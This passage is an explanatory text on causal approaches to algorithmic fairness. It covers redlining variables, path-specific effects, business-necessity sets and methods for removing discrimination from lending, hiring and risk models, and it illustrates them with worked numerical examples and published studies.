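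In both worlds, a person with A = +1 and savings of 1 has a credit score of 0 and a repayment probability of σ(2), or 88 percent. The two worlds also match for every other combination of values, so an analyst could not determine which world produced the data, even with unlimited data on these four variables.

In the first world, the most accurate possible predictor of repayment needs only savings and can use X₁ as its score. In the second, it needs race and the credit score, and it uses A + X₂. Since A + X₂ always equals X₁, each person gets the same score in both worlds. Suppose everyone accepts savings as a resolving variable. In the first world, race affects the predictor's score only through savings, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In the second, race affects the predictor's score directly and also along the path Race → Repayment → Credit score → Prediction. Savings block neither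 path, so the predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination.

The second verdict depends on how the model computes its score. A model in the second world could use savings instead of race and credit score and still give everyone the same score. Every path would then pass through the resolving variable, which would clear the model. An auditor therefore needs to know both the model's inputs and the causal graph, and can't determine either from records of its scores.

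The same two graphs can also be used against *equalised odds*, a popular statistical test that requires a predictor to have the same error rates for both groups. The most accurate predictor that passes this test uses only the credit score, X₂. If repayment is the resolving variable, this predictor has unresolved discrimination in the first world, where race affects the credit score by routes that avoid repayment, but not in the second, where race affects the score only through repayment.

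Data can still be informative about causes, despite the theorem. The two graphs generate the same data only because of a numerical coincidence. In the first graph an arrow leads from race to the credit score, yet the two are unrelated among people with the same repayment record, because separate influences cancel exactly. Researchers often assume *faithfulness*, meaning that no such cancellations occur, which lets them narrow down the possible graphs. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that violations of faithfulness arise naturally when people design predictors. This seems right, since a designer may deliberately make one influence cancel another.

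Even with such assumptions, learning a graph from real data is difficult. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that algorithms for doing so had proved quite successful. But when *Causal Humility* (2026) applied three such algorithms to the same features of the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records for predicting income, no fully directed path from a protected attribute to income appeared in all three graphs. The dataset also does not directly record discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education, which an analyst would most need to know about to label the arrows.

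### Business necessity as a set

In American law, the nearest equivalent of indirect discrimination is "disparate impact". An employer or lender accused of it can defend the practice by showing business necessity. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) formalises this defence as the *business-necessity set*, which contains the variables that are allowed to carry a difference between groups into the decision. A redlining variable is then a mediator outside this set.

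The basic procedure sorts the variables other than the protected attribute and the outcome into two groups. W contains the mediators, and Z contains the confounders, which are related to the protected attribute but not caused by it. The analyst supplies a dataset, this grouping and a business-necessity set, which can be empty or contain Z, W or both. Unless W is in the business-necessity set, the procedure tests whether the indirect effect through the mediators is zero. A nonzero effect is evidence of disparate impact.

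One example uses 2018 census data on US government employees, among whom men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. The procedure attributes an effect of about $5,100 to mediators, including family status, education and type of work. The data scientist in the example decides to excuse differences due to the confounders (age, race and nationality) but not those due to the mediators, so the $5,100 counts as evidence of disparate impact. If she had also excused differences due to the mediators, the same data would have given no such evidence.

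In many cases, a single label for all the mediators is too coarse. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, have used to predict reoffending. In their hypothetical lawsuit, a judge allows the use of age, prior offences and the degree of the charge, but forbids the use of gender and juvenile offences. Prior and juvenile offences are both mediators, so the analyst has to separate their effects. According to *Fair Enough?* (2023), a later version of the framework handles several mediators and confounders, any of which may be a business necessity.

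Confounders can also be on the list, which matters for postcode. Plečko and Bareinboim give postcode as an example of a confounder because they want to allow for a link between race and location without claiming that either causes the other. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) similarly treats residential segregation as a confounder in its analysis of 2022 mortgage applications in New York. Its four mediators are income, credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan size relative to property value. In such a graph, postcode cannot be a redlining variable in Zhang and colleagues' sense because no directed path from race passes through it. A lender could still be using postcode without justification, but the analyst would have to look for this among the spurious effects.

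In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) write the set as a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each path that counts as a business necessity. If every entry is zero, the prediction must satisfy *statistical parity*, meaning that predictions have the same distribution in both groups. If every entry is one, it must satisfy *predictive parity*, meaning that people with the same prediction have the same average outcome, whatever their group. Other lists give standards in between. Many researchers had treated the two kinds of parity as rival definitions of fairness, because a predictor can satisfy both only in special cases. On this account, people who disagree about which parity to require may be disagreeing about which paths are necessary.

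The list also limits the size of the effect along a permitted path. The protected attribute must have no effect on the prediction along a path marked zero, and the same effect on the prediction as on the real outcome along a path marked one. For example, if differences in income lower one group's repayment rate by 4 points, a lender's score may reflect a difference of 4 points through income, but not 10.

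*Mind the Gap* (2024) adds a distinction for cases where a cut-off turns a score into a decision. A cut-off can enlarge a small difference. If a lender approves everyone with a predicted chance of repayment above 50 percent, applicants at 49 and 51 percent receive opposite decisions even though their risk is almost identical. Under *weak* business necessity, a path may contribute to differences in the score, but the cut-off may not add to them. Under *strong* business necessity, both contributions are acceptable. If a path is not a business necessity, neither contribution is acceptable.

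None of these refinements determines what goes into the set. Plečko and Bareinboim expect social consensus and the law to settle this in most cases, although a judge decides in one of their examples and a data scientist in another. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) made the choice themselves in *PopResume*, an audit of hiring software that tested eight AI models on 60,800 artificial CVs for five occupations. They classed education and work experience as business necessities, and names and home addresses as redlining variables, and they describe this as one plausible division among several. Someone who thinks that unequal schooling makes education an unfair criterion could class it as a redlining variable instead, and would then get a different estimate of discrimination from the same CVs and scores.

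## Measuring the effect that passes through a redlining variable

Once an analyst has labelled postcode a redlining variable, measuring how much of the racial gap in loan approvals passes through it means estimating how large the gap would be if race affected approval only through postcode. Comparing approval rates across districts is not enough, because people in different districts may also have different incomes.

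### The path-specific effect

Philosophers often use birth control pills as an example of a cause that works along two paths. The pill raises the risk of thrombosis (blood clots) by producing a chemical in the blood, but it also lowers that risk by preventing pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. In some populations the two effects might cancel out, so that women on the pill had clots as often as other women. The pill would still do harm through the chemical, and a doctor might want to know how much.

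A *path-specific effect* is how much an outcome would change if a change in the cause passed along only certain chosen paths, while everything on the other paths stayed as it was. Naftali Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* analyses the pill in this way, building on Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which extends the idea to any chosen set of paths. Weinberger also borrows Pearl's example about hiring. The test for whether an employer discriminated is whether a Black applicant would have been more likely to get the job if she had not been Black but had the same qualifications. Being Black may also have given her fewer chances to gain qualifications, but that doesn't show that the employer discriminated.

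Zhang and colleagues use path-specific effects to measure discrimination. Let a₀ be the group the analyst starts from, a₁ the group for comparison, and π the set of chosen paths, and let D = 1 stand for a favourable decision. The effect is then:

SE_π(a₁, a₀) = P(D = 1 | do(A = a₁ along π)) − P(D = 1 | do(A = a₀))

The last term is the ordinary approval rate of the starting group. The term before it is the approval rate that group would have if the change to a₁ affected the decision only along π. The result measures direct discrimination when π contains only the arrow from A to D, indirect discrimination when π contains every path through a redlining variable, and the whole gap in approval rates when π contains all the directed paths.

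To calculate the effect, the analyst looks at the variables that A affects directly. Those that begin a chosen path take the values they would have in group a₁, and the others keep the values they have in group a₀. If postcode is the only redlining variable in the loan graph, this means combining one group's postcodes with the other group's incomes:

P(loan | do(race = majority along the postcode path)) = Σ P(loan | postcode, income) × P(postcode | majority) × P(income | minority)

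The sum runs over every combination of postcode and income.

### The loan graph in numbers

Suppose that a lender keeps a list of districts it dislikes. Of the minority applicants, 70 percent live in a listed postcode and 40 percent have a high income. Of the majority applicants, 20 percent live in a listed postcode and 60 percent have a high income. Within each group, postcode and income are unrelated. The lender never sees anyone's race, and an applicant's chance of approval is:

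0.3 + 0.5 (if income is high) − 0.2 (if the postcode is listed)

The approval rates of the two groups follow directly:

- Minority: 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.36
- Majority: 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.56

If the minority applicants had the majority's postcodes but kept their own incomes, the share living in listed postcodes would fall from 70 to 20 percent, and their approval rate would be 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.46. The effect through postcode is 0.46 − 0.36 = 0.10, half of the 0.20 gap. The other half passes through income.

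How much of this counts as indirect discrimination depends on which variables the analyst labels as redlining variables. With the same data and arithmetic, an analyst who labels neither postcode nor income finds none, one who labels only postcode finds 0.10, and one who also labels income, perhaps because employers underpaid the minority, finds 0.20. If the legal threshold is 0.05, the lender passes in the first case and fails in the other two.

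Some people are uneasy about imagining a change in someone's race. In the exchange *Adan Becerra writes to Tyler VanderWeele* (2019), the epidemiologist VanderWeele advises a researcher not to interpret such estimates as effects of race. The indirect effect can instead be read as the part of an existing gap that would disappear if an intervention gave the mediator the same distribution in both groups. On this reading, the 0.10 means that the gap in approvals would halve if both groups lived in the same places in the same proportions.

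### The direction of the comparison

The example is simple because the lender penalises everyone equally for a listed postcode. Suppose instead that it penalises only low earners. High earners have a 0.8 chance of approval wherever they live, while low earners have a 0.3 chance outside the listed districts and a 0.1 chance inside them. The table gives approval rates for every combination of the two groups' postcodes and incomes.

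| Postcodes of | Incomes of | Same penalty for everyone | Penalty for low earners only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | Minority | 0.36 | 0.416 |
| Majority | Minority | 0.46 | 0.476 |
| Minority | Majority | 0.46 | 0.544 |
| Majority | Majority | 0.56 | 0.584 |

When the penalty applies only to low earners, the gap between the groups is 0.168. Giving the minority the majority's postcodes raises their approval rate by 0.06. Giving the majority the minority's postcodes lowers theirs by only 0.04, because a smaller share of the majority are low earners. An analyst could defensibly report that postcode accounts for either 36 percent or 24 percent of the gap.

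The separate effects also no longer add up to the gap of 0.168. Measured from the minority, the effect through postcode is 0.06 and the effect through income is 0.128. Their sum, 0.188, is too large because a low earner in a listed district can avoid the penalty either by living elsewhere or by earning more, and adding the effects counts some of these cases twice. Measured from the majority, the two effects are 0.04 and 0.108 in size, and their sum, 0.148, is too small. The effects add up to the gap only if the analyst measures one in each direction, which gives 0.06 + 0.108 = 0.168 or 0.04 + 0.128 = 0.168.

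Weinberger proves the general version of this result for a cause with a direct and an indirect path, and concludes that describing path-specific effects as shares of a total is misleading. Weinberger (2022) applies the point to race in *Path-Specific Discrimination*. A change from Black to white has different effects from a change from white to Black, so talk of what a path "contributes" is ambiguous.

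This ambiguity can determine whether a lender is found to discriminate. To test for discrimination against a minority, Zhang and colleagues start from the minority, so with a threshold of 0.05 they would find against the lender who penalises low earners. If the lender penalised only high earners, the two figures would swap, and the effect starting from the minority would be 0.04. They would then clear the lender, although the penalty is just as large and the districts are the same. They also run the test starting from the majority, but this is meant to detect discrimination against the majority and would not help here.

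When rejected minority applicants complain, it seems right to start from the minority, since the applicants want to know how they would have fared without the disadvantage. The majority's figure measures how much that group gains by living elsewhere. Weinberger also asks whether discrimination is a property of paths or of path-specific effects. If it is a property of paths, a lender with an unjustified postcode penalty discriminates whichever group the analyst starts from, and the figures measure only how much difference the penalty makes. This view fits the loan case better, because the lender's conduct doesn't depend on the direction of the comparison.

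### When income affects postcode

Suppose now that income affects where people live. The chosen set then includes the path Race → Income → Postcode → Loan, because it passes through the redlining variable, but not the path Race → Income → Loan. To work out the effect through postcode, the analyst must give each minority applicant two incomes at once. The income they would have had as a member of the majority affects where they would live, while the lender sees their actual income.

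A variable in this position is called a *recanting witness*. A chosen path runs from the protected attribute through it to the decision, and another path from it to the decision lies outside the chosen set. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) derives graphical conditions for when such effects can be calculated. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the effect can be calculated from data on past decisions if and only if there is no recanting witness, assuming the graph is correct and includes every common cause.

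A numerical case shows what is missing from the data. Keep the lender who penalises only low earners, and suppose that people live in listed postcodes at these rates:

- Minority: 90 percent of low earners and 40 percent of high earners
- Majority: 50 percent of low earners and no high earners

The overall shares are still 70 and 20 percent. Out of 1,000 minority applicants, 400 have a high income and 600 a low one, and the lender approves 392 on average.

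The analyst now needs to know which of the 600 low earners would have had high incomes as members of the majority. The records show only that 60 percent of the majority have high incomes, which fits at least two possibilities. In the first, the 400 high earners would still have had high incomes, and 200 of the low earners would have joined them. Half of the remaining 400 low earners would have lived in listed postcodes. Using these postcodes with the applicants' actual incomes, the lender would approve 460 people, so the effect is 0.068. In the second, all 600 low earners would have had high incomes and all 400 high earners would have had low ones. None of the 600 would then live in a listed postcode, so the lender would approve 500 people and the effect would be 0.108.

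The second possibility is far-fetched, but the records do not rule out it or anything in between. The analyst can settle on 0.068 by assuming that nobody would have earned less as a member of the majority, which is plausible but impossible to check. If the penalty were the same for everyone, the problem would disappear, because only the overall share of people in listed postcodes would matter. It would also disappear if the analyst labelled income instead of postcode, since every path leaving income would then count. The choice of which variable to label therefore affects both whether an effect can be measured and how large it is. *PC-Fairness* (2019) describes the difficulty of getting a unique answer from observational data as common to all causal measures of fairness.

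### Marital status in two censuses

Zhang and colleagues tested their measure on the Adult dataset of American census records and the 2001 Dutch census. In both, they treated sex as the protected attribute and marital status as the redlining variable. Positive values mean a disadvantage for women.

| Dataset | Records | Decision | Direct effect | Effect through marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
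| Adult | 65,123 | Income | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| Dutch census | 60,421 | Occupation | 0.220 | 0.001 |

With a threshold of 0.05, they found indirect but not direct discrimination in the Adult data, and direct but not indirect discrimination in the Dutch data. They then used the same measure to check whether they had removed the discrimination. These results show that the method can distinguish the two kinds of discrimination, which a single gap between men and women would combine, but there are several reasons to doubt the figures.

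Zhang and colleagues do not defend their choice of marital status as a redlining variable. They define a redlining variable by whether a decision-maker could justify using it, but no single person decides the incomes in a census. An employer who favours married men would create an effect through marital status, and so would couples in which the wife works shorter hours after marrying. The measure counts both as discrimination. If marital status were not labelled a redlining variable, the effect of 0.175 through it would count as an acceptable difference.

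The figure also looks too large. Suppose the data divided people into married and unmarried, and marriage raised the chance of a high income by as much as 50 percentage points. An effect of 17.5 points would then require the share of married people to be 35 points higher among men than among women. But each marriage between a man and a woman adds one married man and one married woman, so a gap that large would probably come from which men and women the records include.

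Zhang and colleagues also reduced every variable in the Adult data to two classes, because the time needed to learn a graph grows very quickly with the number of values. Merging values in this way can create false direct effects. Suppose a lender approves 20 percent of low earners, 50 percent of middle earners and 80 percent of high earners, regardless of race. An analyst merges the middle and high earners into one class. If high earners make up half of the white applicants in that class but only a quarter of the Black applicants, the class's approval rate is 65 percent for white applicants and 57.5 percent for Black applicants. The analyst sees a gap of 7.5 points between people with apparently equal incomes, which exceeds the threshold for direct discrimination.

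Leaving out a mediator altogether has the same result, as with the loan officers who react to accents. The Dutch figure of 0.220 includes every influence of sex on occupation that doesn't pass through the other recorded variables. If the census didn't record field of study, for example, some of the figure could come from differences in what men and women studied, even if no employer treated them differently.

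### Errors in the graph

All these calculations take the causal graph as given. Zhang and colleagues learned theirs with the PC algorithm, which starts by connecting every pair of variables. It deletes a connection if the two variables are statistically independent, possibly after accounting for others, and then works out the direction of as many arrows as it can. The researchers also sorted the variables into tiers and ruled out arrows from a later tier to an earlier one. In the Adult data, sex, age, race and native country were in the first tier, education and marital status in the second, and everything else in the third. Income and occupation were both in the third tier, so this rule did not stop the algorithm from making occupation an effect of income.

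Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2024), in *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both*, recommend a similar arrangement with the outcome alone in the last tier. Such constraints made the learned graphs more accurate in their tests on artificial data, for which they knew the true graph.

Tiers cannot make up for a variable that is missing from the data. Cohausz and colleagues give the example of students whose motivation affects their results in two courses. Suppose the courses are chemistry and history, and the chemistry professor marks women down while the history professor is fair. Women with a given chemistry grade are then more motivated on average than men with the same grade, because they had to overcome the unfair marking, so they do better in history. If the data don't include motivation, an algorithm is likely to draw an arrow from sex to the history grade, and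 an analyst would conclude that the history professor favours women.

Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2025) describe a method called LD3 in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*. Instead of learning the whole graph, LD3 searches only for variables with an arrow into the decision and checks whether the protected attribute is one of them. They applied it to the American waiting list for liver transplants, using records of 21,101 patients from 2017–2019 and 22,807 from 2020–2022. In both periods, LD3 found a direct arrow from sex to receiving a liver. The PC algorithm also found evidence of direct discrimination, but it drew arrows from weight to sex and from blood type to age, and it took at least 2,295 times as long.

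LD3's guarantees assume that the data include every direct cause of the decision, which is probably not true in Maasch and colleagues' other test, on COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. In the records of 6,150 people, LD3 found an arrow from race to the risk score, but no significant direct effect of race on whether people reoffended within two years. Race is not an input to COMPAS, so the arrow to the score probably represents an effect that passes through answers missing from the dataset. Maasch and colleagues warn that unobserved variables could explain some of the effects. LD3 also cannot distinguish mediators from confounders, so it can't measure how much of an effect passes through a redlining variable.

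### Oximeters and mortgages

The pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin, tends to read too high for dark-skinned patients. Doctors may then underestimate how much help a patient needs. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) measured how much these errors affect the use of breathing machines in intensive care. They used data from 37,222 admissions at hospitals across the United States (the eICU dataset) and 4,897 at one Boston hospital (MIMIC-IV).

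In the researchers' graph, laboratory results and vital signs are also mediators, and they can affect the oxygen measurements, just as income can affect postcode. The researchers avoid a recanting witness by counting only the path on which race affects the oxygen measurements directly. They compare Black patients with the same patients given the oxygen measurements they would have had if they were white, leaving the other results unchanged.

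| Effect on Black patients through oxygen measurements | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ventilation | −0.21 points | −0.46 points |
| Length of ventilation | +2.3 hours | +7.4 hours |

The effect was therefore tiny on who received ventilation but larger on how long they received it. A repeat analysis left out the laboratory results and vital signs, much as an earlier study had done, and showed that this could exaggerate the disparity or even reverse its direction.

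The whole 7.4 hours can't safely be attributed to faulty readings, because the oxygen measurements in the model include the oximeter reading, the more accurate result of a blood test and the difference between them. A real difference in patients' oxygen levels would therefore act through the same path as the device's error, although only the error is plainly unfair. The study also left out patients without a blood test close in time to an oximeter reading. If a falsely reassuring reading led a doctor not to order the test, the patients the device harmed most could be missing from the data. The researchers acknowledge that the data could not determine the effect if the oxygen measurements and the other results had a hidden common cause. An unrecorded difference in how ill patients were would be such a cause.

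*Decomposing Discrimination* studies mortgage lending, which is closer to the loan graph. It analyses 89,465 applications in New York State in 2022, in which lenders refused 17.0 percent of Black applicants and 9.5 percent of white applicants. It estimates the total effect of race at 7.9 percentage points, of which 6.1 pass through four financial mediators and 1.9 are direct (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 3.6). The largest share, 2.4 points, passes through the ratio of debt to income. The four shares add up because the study scaled them to do so. The example of the two lenders shows that such effects need not add up without scaling.

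The study had no credit scores, so it inferred them from the loan's interest rate for approved applicants and from the lender's stated reason for refusal for rejected applicants. The mediator is therefore partly a product of the decision it is meant to explain. If a lender turned down a Black applicant because of race and wrote "credit history" on the form, the study would tend to count the refusal as an effect of poor credit. According to the study, errors in the inferred scores should make the indirect effect look too small, but this kind of error would make it look too large and would hide direct discrimination.

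A more basic problem is that the calculation takes the refusal rate among people who have certain finances as the rate that would result from giving everyone those finances. The two rates can differ when a hidden cause, such as inherited wealth, affects both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. In the same way, people who exercise can have healthier hearts even if exercise does nothing for the heart. The study allows for such causes and tries to handle them by giving each applicant finances drawn at random from a group's distribution, instead of the finances that applicant would have had. But this method still treats the two rates as equal, so the argument does not support the study's claim that its 1.9 points are a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination.

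The study also does not measure redlining, because it treats neighbourhood as a confounder and so in effect compares applicants from similar neighbourhoods. Minorities made up an average of 57.7 percent of residents in Black applicants' neighbourhoods and 27.2 percent in white applicants' neighbourhoods. The study acknowledges that neighbourhood may be a mediator, and that treating it as one would increase the indirect effect. With neighbourhood treated as a confounder, the study's two figures would barely change if a lender marked down every application from a mostly Black neighbourhood.

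## Removing the influence of a redlining variable

In the loan graph, a lender can stop redlining by deleting postcodes from its data, because postcode affects only the decision. Kilbertus and colleagues prove more generally that leaving a variable out of the inputs removes its influence if no directed path leads from it to any other input. In practice, such a path often exists. Where people live affects what their houses are worth and which schools they attend, so postcode still has some influence on a model that uses house values or exam results.

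An analyst who regards exam results as a fair criterion can just delete postcode from the inputs. Other analysts may also want to remove postcode's influence on the remaining inputs, which takes more work.

### Cancelling the influence inside the model

Kilbertus and colleagues work through a case in which every relationship is linear. Suppose an employer predicts job performance from a rating of the applicant's neighbourhood (P) and a test score (X), and that race (A) affects both:

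- P = αA + noise
- X = α′A + βP + noise
- Prediction = aP + bX

The Greek letters describe the world, while the employer chooses a and b. The first step is to intervene on the neighbourhood by setting P to some value p. This cuts the arrow from race to neighbourhood, but p still affects the test score. Substituting the equation for X into the prediction gives:

Prediction = (a + bβ)p + b(α′A + noise)

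The prediction must not depend on p, so a + bβ = 0, which gives a = −bβ. The prediction becomes b(X − βP), and the employer can fit the remaining weight b to its data in the usual way.

For a numerical example, let race A be +1 for the majority and −1 for the minority, with equal numbers in each group. Let neighbourhood P = A + noise with variance 1, and let the test score X = 60 + 2A + 5P + noise. The majority then averages 67 and the minority 53. Deleting P leaves this 14-point gap in the scores unchanged. Subtracting 5P from the scores reduces the gap to 4 points, all of which come from the direct arrow from race to the test score. Under the benevolent viewpoint, this remainder is acceptable because that path contains no proxy.

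The model therefore needs the neighbourhood rating as an input to cancel its influence. If two applicants both score 60, one from a neighbourhood rated 0 and the other from one rated 2, their adjusted scores are 60 and 50, so the second applicant ranks lower purely because of her address. Kilbertus and colleagues separately define *individual proxy discrimination* as giving people with the same features different predictions because of a proxy, and the cancelling model meets this definition. The adjustment makes sense if the extra 10 points reflect better coaching and not better skills, but it makes the prediction worse if they reflect skills the job requires.

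A tempting shortcut is to draw the best-fitting line through the test scores and neighbourhood ratings and subtract whatever the line predicts. Kilbertus and colleagues warn that this generally gives the wrong β, because race is a common cause of both variables. In the example, the slope of the line is:

β + αα′ × variance of A / variance of P = 5 + (1 × 2 × 1)/2 = 6

Subtracting 6P removes too much. Moving someone to a neighbourhood rated one point higher would lower the adjusted score by a point, so the model penalises good neighbourhoods. Yet the gap between the groups shrinks to 2 points, and an auditor who looked only at the gap would prefer the faulty version. Fitting the line to race and neighbourhood together gives the correct 5 in this example, but the employer needs to record race. Even the joint fit fails if a hidden factor such as family wealth also affects both variables. Kilbertus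 and colleagues describe estimating such effects as a hard problem, and they did not test their procedure on data.

On the sceptic's view, the model must cancel every influence of race that doesn't pass through a resolving variable. It can do this only if race is one of its inputs. Otherwise, the only option in the linear case is to drop the test score, which also removes the influence that the sceptic accepts.

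Chiappa and Isaac give an example in which ordinary training produces the cancellation. Students on a music degree take one test at the start and another at the end. The first test marks women down relative to men of the same aptitude, but the final one does not. A model that predicts final scores from first scores alone therefore predicts scores that are too low for women. A model that also receives the students' sex adds back the marks that women lost, because this makes its predictions more accurate. If the final test also marked women down, an accurate model would reproduce that unfairness.

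### Repairing the record of past decisions

Zhang and colleagues leave the applicants' features alone and change the decisions in the training data. Their algorithm starts from the probability of approval for each combination of the factors that directly affect the decision. It then searches for new probabilities that solve the following problem:

minimise Σ (P′(v) − P(v))², subject to SE_π ≤ τ

Here v runs over every combination of values in the data, P is the original distribution, P′ is the repaired one and τ is the legal threshold. The threshold applies separately to the direct effect and to the effect through redlining variables, in both directions of comparison. The algorithm generates a new dataset from the solution, and a model trained on it should learn the repaired decisions.

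The lender who takes 0.2 off the chance of approval for everyone in a listed postcode produces an effect of 0.10. Halving the penalty would reduce the effect to a threshold of 0.05. The algorithm might meet that threshold with a smaller overall change by adjusting the penalty differently for high and low earners.

Because the algorithm changes the data as little as possible, it tends to reduce the effect only to the threshold. In the Adult data, the effect of sex through marital status fell from 0.175 to 0.049, and in the Dutch census the direct effect fell from 0.220 to 0.050. The repaired data pass the legal test, but women still face a disadvantage of about 5 points.

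Zhang and colleagues also trained models on the repaired Adult data and applied them to new people. With one common type of model, the effect through marital status was 0.041 and accuracy was 80.5 percent. An earlier repair method, which alters the other features to reveal less about sex, was slightly more accurate at 81.5 percent but left an effect of 0.167. A second type of model gave almost the same results. Two other earlier methods left effects of 0.271 and 0.192 and were about 77 percent accurate.

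The comparison may understate how well the method that alters features works. The method reduced the effect in the training data to 0.050, but the researchers then applied the models to people with unaltered features. Altering those features in the same way might have reduced the effect there too.

Part of the missing percentage point of accuracy may not be a real loss. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against the original incomes, which contain discrimination by their own measure of it, so a model that stops reproducing the discrimination will get some of these incomes "wrong". They also don't report the accuracy of a model trained on unrepaired data, which would show the full loss of accuracy from the repair.

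If income affects postcode, the data do not determine the effect through postcode, so the algorithm can't check it against a threshold. In that case, Zhang and colleagues delete the arrows into the decision from postcode and from anything that postcode affects. In the loan graph, this would leave the lender with only income. If the graph also included house value, which postcode affects, the lender couldn't use that either, even if everyone accepted its use.

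### Correcting the applicants' features

Chiappa and Isaac describe a method that corrects features one applicant at a time. The model uses a feature unchanged if the protected attribute does not affect it, or affects it only along fair paths. It replaces any other feature with an estimate of what the feature would have been if the applicant had belonged to a reference group along the unfair paths. In their linear example of university admissions, sex affects the choice of department D with weight θ, and the correction is:

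corrected D = D − θa + θā

Here a is the applicant's actual sex and ā is the reference value. The other influences on the applicant's choice of department stay in D. When the relationships are not linear, the analyst has to infer these influences for each applicant from the data, typically by drawing many plausible values and averaging the predictions.

In the earlier hiring example, a minority applicant with a neighbourhood rating of 0 and a test score of 60 is one point above her group's average rating of −1. A majority applicant one point above the majority average would have a rating of 2, which would add 10 points to the test score. The method therefore gives the minority applicant a rating of 2 and a score of 70. A majority applicant with the same original rating and score keeps both. Cancelling the neighbourhood's influence would have given both applicants an adjusted score of 60.

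The two methods suit different objections to using postcode. Cancelling removes the neighbourhood's whole effect on the score, including differences between people of the same race, while correction removes only the part that comes from race. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), which develops correction for more complex models, presents this as an advantage because the corrected features keep their fair information. It is an advantage if the objection is to the racial history behind people's addresses. But if using a postcode is unjustified in itself, as the definition of a redlining variable implies, correction is not enough, because the score still depends partly on neighbourhood.

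Correction also treats two applicants with identical records differently because of their race. Plečko and Bareinboim describe the American doctrine of disparate treatment as prohibiting the use of the protected attribute in the decision process. An employer who corrected scores to be fair could therefore face a claim of direct discrimination.

*CausalPre* (2025) processes the training data so that every directed path from the protected attribute to the outcome contains at least one variable the analyst has declared admissible. Any reasonable model trained on the processed data then meets the same condition. However, the condition ignores the order of the variables on a path, so a lender who redlines can still meet it.

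*FairPFN* (2025) presents a pre-trained model that works on tabular data without a causal graph. On two real datasets, the model reduced the average effect of the protected attribute on predictions to below 0.01, with accuracy close to that of an unconstrained model. In one test, however, reducing the influence of race made the predictions more closely correlated with sex. The method removes the entire effect of the attribute. Removing only the part that passes through postcode is harder because it requires knowing which part that is.

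### The cost in accuracy

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure what it costs to remove each kind of effect. Their *path-specific excess loss* is the increase in a model's error when the model must also satisfy one more constraint:

excess loss = error with the effect removed − error before its removal

The effects that remain must match those in the real outcome, in line with Plečko and Bareinboim's account of business necessity. The loss from removing an effect depends on which effects the analyst has already removed. The analyst can remove direct, indirect and spurious effects in six orders, so Plečko and Bareinboim average the loss over all six.

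They apply this to COMPAS, where the protected attribute is race, and to a dataset on credit card defaults, where it is sex. They measure accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffends (or defaults) above a randomly chosen person who doesn't.

| Dataset | Effect removed | Loss of AUROC | Reduction in the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Indirect | About 12% | 5% |
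| COMPAS | Spurious | About 6% | 3% |
| Credit card defaults | Indirect | 5% | 1.5% |

Removing the direct effect barely reduced accuracy in either dataset, because the direct effect was already very small. In COMPAS, removing the spurious effect reduced the gap slightly more for each unit of lost accuracy than removing the indirect effect did. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that, from a causal point of view, fairness and accuracy almost always conflict. Other researchers have found negligible losses of accuracy, but according to Plečko and Bareinboim they often required only equal error rates, which a perfect predictor would satisfy.

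These figures cover all the mediators together, so they don't show what would be lost by removing the influence of juvenile offences, say, while keeping that of prior offences. Plečko and Bareinboim extend the method to individual paths, but the number of possible orders then grows very quickly.

Recorded reoffending, the outcome in COMPAS, is also a poor standard for judging a model's accuracy. Chiappa and Isaac point out that police in the United States concentrate patrols and stops in a few neighbourhoods, where residents are disproportionately non-white and poor. Records of reoffending therefore depend partly on where police patrol and stop people. A model that removes the influence of neighbourhood could predict these records less accurately even if it predicted crime more accurately, so the loss of 12 percent may overstate how much worse the model is at predicting crime.

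### Fair policies that defeat the decision-maker's aims

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, raise a more serious problem. They imagine a college with limited places that sees only each applicant's race and test score. In their graph, race affects educational opportunities, which affect how well prepared applicants are. Opportunities also affect test scores separately, for instance through coaching. The admissions committee accepts the influence of race through preparation, but rejects the path Race → Opportunities → Test score → Admission.

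The committee's members want to admit students who will graduate, and some of them also want a more diverse class. Each member values the admission of an applicant at:

chance of graduating if admitted + λ (if the applicant belongs to the under-represented group)

The members can disagree about λ, provided that it isn't negative. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if there is another policy, within the number of places, that every member would prefer, whatever their λ. This definition depends only on the preferences of the people who make the decision, so a dominated policy doesn't necessarily leave every group of applicants worse off, although it may well leave the under-represented group worse off.

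Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants and calculated the best policy that satisfied path-specific fairness, but another available policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. They also proved that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated.

In the college example, the only fair policy is a lottery in which everyone has the same chance. Suppose minority applicants with a score of 1,500 have a 90 percent chance of admission and nobody has a higher chance. If their race were different along the unfair path, these applicants would have a range of scores, and fairness requires their average chance to stay at 90 percent. Since nobody's chance is higher than that, majority applicants must have a 90 percent chance at every score in the range. A minority applicant with a score of 900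 would, with a different race, be a majority applicant with some other score and a 90 percent chance, so her actual chance must also be 90 percent. The same argument applies to everyone, so all applicants must have the same chance, which can be at most 25 percent if there are places for only a quarter of them.

The proof changes both the test score and the race that the committee sees. If it changed only the score, the chance of admission could differ between groups, even though scores would make no difference within a group.

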